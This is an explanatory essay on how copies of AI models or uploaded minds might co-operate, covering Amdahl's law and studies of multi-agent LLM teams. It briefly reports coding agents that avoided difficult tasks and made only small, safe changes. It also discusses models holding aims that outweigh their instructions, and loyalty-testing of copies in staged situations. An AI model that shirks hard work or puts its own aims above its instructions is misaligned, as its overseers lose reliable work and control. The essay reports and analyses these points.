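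Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how uploads might form a superorganism, which he defined as a set of related uploads who are ready to sacrifice themselves for its aims. Its managers would test one saved upload at length, including in staged situations, until they were sure of its loyalties. They would then run copies of it, delete each one before experience could change its values, and start a fresh copy in its place. A government could staff its army and police this way. It might also start a war knowing that retaliation would destroy 90% of its population, because it could replace the dead from saved files. Shulman also suggested that two governments that distrusted each other could send joint teams of copies to check that both were keeping a treaty, and reset the teams regularly so that they couldn't pass on military secrets.

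Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argued that minds with identical values can still co-ordinate badly, and that ordinary contracts and property rights would provide most of the gains Shulman described. He also thought a group of short-lived copies of one mind would innovate less. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge afterwards, and the single version that does best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. He accepted that workers copied from the same trained upload would find it somewhat easier to agree.

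Language models already work a little like Shulman's uploads, since each instance starts from the same tested state and usually ends with its task. But an instance gets much of its goal from its instructions, so two copies of a model may bargain against each other for different customers. Instances form a copy clan only if one owner gives them all the same aim, or if the model has aims of its own that outweigh its instructions.

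### Work that copies can't divide

Copies that co-operate perfectly still have to wait for one another if each step depends on the last. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula from 1967 for how much faster a program runs on several processors. If n processors can share a fraction f of the work, and one of them has to do the rest alone, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Suppose a job takes one copy ten hours, and copies can split 90% of it. Ten copies need one hour for the part they can't split and 54 minutes for the rest. A thousand copies need one hour and 32 seconds. No number of copies can finish in less than an hour, so the speed-up is never more than tenfold.

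| Copies | Speed-up if they can share 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |
| 1 million | 10 | 100 | 999 |

Sotala also gives a reply from the computer scientist John Gustafson, who pointed out that people with more processors often take on a larger problem instead of doing the same one faster. The processors can usually share most of the added work. In ten hours, a thousand copies could spend one hour on the indivisible part and then nine hours each on the rest, doing 900 times as much work as one copy would. A drug company could study far more compounds this way, though its first drug might not be ready much sooner.

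The owner can also shorten the part that can't be divided by running fewer copies at a higher speed. In Dean's forecast, the same chips can run a few copies 30 times as fast as they can run many, which would cut the hour to two minutes. This doesn't help if the hour is spent waiting for a chemical reaction or somebody's signature.

Yudkowsky had a different objection, about the quality of thought. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't do what one human can. Similarly, he argued that a thousand scientists who have between them read every paper in a field aren't equal to one scientist who has read them all. The one scientist can compare the papers directly, while the group has to discuss them in words, which carry little information compared with the connections inside a brain. He still thought numbers mattered, since agriculture changed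 history simply by supporting more people. But if one copy of an AI can't understand a problem however long it works, a thousand copies may not understand it either.

### Teams of agents against one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four on six kinds of work. The study tested 260 combinations of model, task and type of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some teams had a co-ordinating agent, some discussed the task as equals, some combined the two, and in others the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers. A team's total number of steps had the same limit as a single agent's.

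| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with a team, from worst to best type |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing bugs in software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

(The changes are relative, so +81% in finance means a rise from 35% to 63%.)

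Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent read the news about a company, another read its official filings, a third looked at its operations, and the co-ordinator combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks don't divide this way. A single agent made a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see.

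On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents and used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is only a rough guide, because their statistical model explains 37% of the variation in results. Newer models exceed 45% on more of these tasks, but people also give them harder work.

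A larger gain came from Claude Research, an Anthropic product in which one instance of Claude Opus 4 divides a question among several instances of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), it beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's own test. Simon Willison's blog quotes an Anthropic example in which the single agent, searching slowly one step at a time, failed to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500.

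The team also used 3.75 times as many tokens as the single agent. The Decoder reports that the number of tokens explained about 80% of the differences in performance in Anthropic's tests, so much of the gain may have come from doing more work, regardless of how the agents organised it. Epoch AI replies that one agent often can't make good use of so many tokens, because models still struggle with very long texts. Working in parallel also saves up to 90% of the time on complex questions in Claude Research. Most teams of agents so far have followed detailed prompts to divide up work and co-ordinate, but Epoch AI expects developers to train future models to do this. It thinks most economically important tasks can be divided into parts that need little shared context, but calls the true share an open problem.

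A fairer test is to let the single agent try several times. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies this way. Of the comparisons where a team had beaten a single attempt, 123 also had results for several independent attempts, usually combined by a vote. The team's advantage disappeared in 53 of those 123.

In one of the nine studies, five copies of a model answered each question separately and then debated it. The average score was 67.0% for one copy and 71.5% after the debate, but a simple vote among the copies' initial answers scored 74.7%. Compared with the vote, the debate used extra tokens and scored three points lower. Six of the nine studies set out to check claims about teams sceptically, so the overall proportion may not be typical. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reached the conclusion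 in its title by allowing a team and a single agent the same number of calls to the model.

These tests mostly use short tasks, but people want teams of agents largely for long ones. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 instances of Claude wrote a program that turns C code into machine instructions. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000, and the resulting 100,000 lines of code could compile the Linux operating system. According to slides from UT Austin, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million over two weeks. The programs their compiler produced were less efficient than those produced by GCC, a standard compiler, with GCC's optimisations turned off. According to the slides, the project is evidence of what a team can do, but not that 16 agents are the best way to do it, and one unfinished part can hold up all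 16.

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, has run hundreds of agents on the same code for weeks. Its early teams had no hierarchy. According to a third-party summary, *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding*, 20 agents did only as much work as two or three, because they kept waiting for one another to release shared files. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor did better with what Fortune (2026) describes as planners, workers and judges, but it says co-ordination "remains a hard problem".

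One reason a hierarchy helps is that it reduces the number of messages. If each of n copies reads a message from every other copy, they read n × (n − 1) messages in each round, which is 20 for five copies, 870 for 30 and almost a million for a thousand. Tokens used to read messages can't be used for thinking, and *Think More or Read More?* (2026) calculates that a debating team with a fixed number of tokens therefore has a best size, which depends on that number. In a hierarchy, a worker may need to read only its planner's instructions, but it then knows less about what the others are doing.

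### Copies that make the same mistakes

Copies can attempt the same problem independently, without exchanging messages. If one copy has a 1% chance of solving each problem, and a program can recognise a correct answer, 100 independent attempts at a problem have a 63% chance of producing at least one. If the model instead always solves 1% of problems and never solves the rest, one copy has the same average score, but 100 copies are no better than one. Real models are somewhere between these cases. Copies have the same weights, so they have the same gaps in their knowledge. Unless somebody gives them different instructions or information, their attempts differ only because of the randomness in choosing each token.

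If nothing can check the answers, the copies have to vote on them or discuss them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested both methods with copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The copies had to choose the best of four candidates. Every copy saw the same four facts, which favoured a wrong candidate. Six more facts favoured the right one, but each copy saw only two of them.

| Method | Correct choices |
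|---|---|
| One copy that sees all the facts | 92.5% |
| Guessing at random | 25% |
| Debate among five copies | 18.2% |
| Vote among five answers | 7.7% |
| Vote among 30 answers | 1.0% |

In a sample of the debates, about 79% of the copies' first answers named the wrong candidate, so having more copies vote made the wrong result more certain.

The debate could have worked, because the five copies had all the facts between them. But in 94% of cases, at least one copy left out a fact it had been given. A copy that chose the wrong candidate, and saw that the other four had chosen the same one, changed its answer 4% of the time, compared with 63% when the other copies' messages were replaced with text about unrelated questions. None of the copies had anything to gain by withholding facts, so this failure fits Hanson's point that shared aims don't guarantee good co-ordination.

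Five copies of the same model also debated ordinary exam questions, all with the same information. After the debate, all five agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently. A person supervising such a team could easily mistake this agreement for evidence that the answer was right.

Adding more copies of a model to a debate may help very little. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that on difficult exam questions, 30 debating copies of a small Qwen model were worth about 1.12 independent ones. The 30 copies scored 57.9%, compared with 55.5% for one copy alone.

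Larger models may be better at this. *TeamGym* (2026) tested teams of GPT-5.5 agents on legal problems and found the largest gains when the limit on each message rose from 32 to 128 tokens. Part of the difficulty was probably that the agents lacked room to explain. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, mixing Llama with a Qwen model made their errors less alike but raised the score of a vote by only 0.3 percentage points.

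### Sharing what one copy learns

In a passage from *Superintelligence* reproduced by AI Impacts, Bostrom imagines a billion copies of an AI that regularly synchronise their databases, so that each knows everything any of them learned in the previous hour. He adds that this requires a standard format for memories, which the first uploads wouldn't have. Sotala suggests that digital minds might exchange skills as separate modules. In the extreme case, a whole population could rely on a few shared modules and learn very little individually.

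Copies of a language model start from the same weights, but what one copy learns during a task normally reaches the others only if somebody passes on written notes or trains the model further.

Notes are quick to write, but the time needed to read them limits how many copies can share them. If a thousand copies each wrote a 500-token note every hour, each copy would have about 500,000 tokens to read an hour. With a billion copies, each would have about 500 billion. A person or another copy would have to select or summarise the notes, which would lose some details.

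An owner can start new copies from one experienced instance's saved KV cache instead of giving them notes, but has no equally simple way to combine the caches of a hundred instances that have learned different things. Hanson saw a similar problem with uploads that had adapted to different jobs.

Further training can combine many copies' experience in one set of weights, without taking up space in any copy's context window. But training on a token takes about three times as much computation as writing it, so a developer who trained the model on everything its copies wrote would have only a quarter of the total computation left for the copies' work. A billion copies each writing 35 tokens a second would produce 126 trillion tokens an hour, more than eight times the text used to train DeepSeek-V3.

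Most of that text would be routine or repetitive. Training on the most useful 1% would add only about 3% to the computation, if the developer could identify it. Training on new material can also damage skills the model already has, so a developer would want to test each version before replacing the old one. Updates therefore tend to be months apart, as with Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, rather than an hour apart, as Bostrom imagined. But once a new version is ready, even copies doing unrelated work can have its new skills within minutes.
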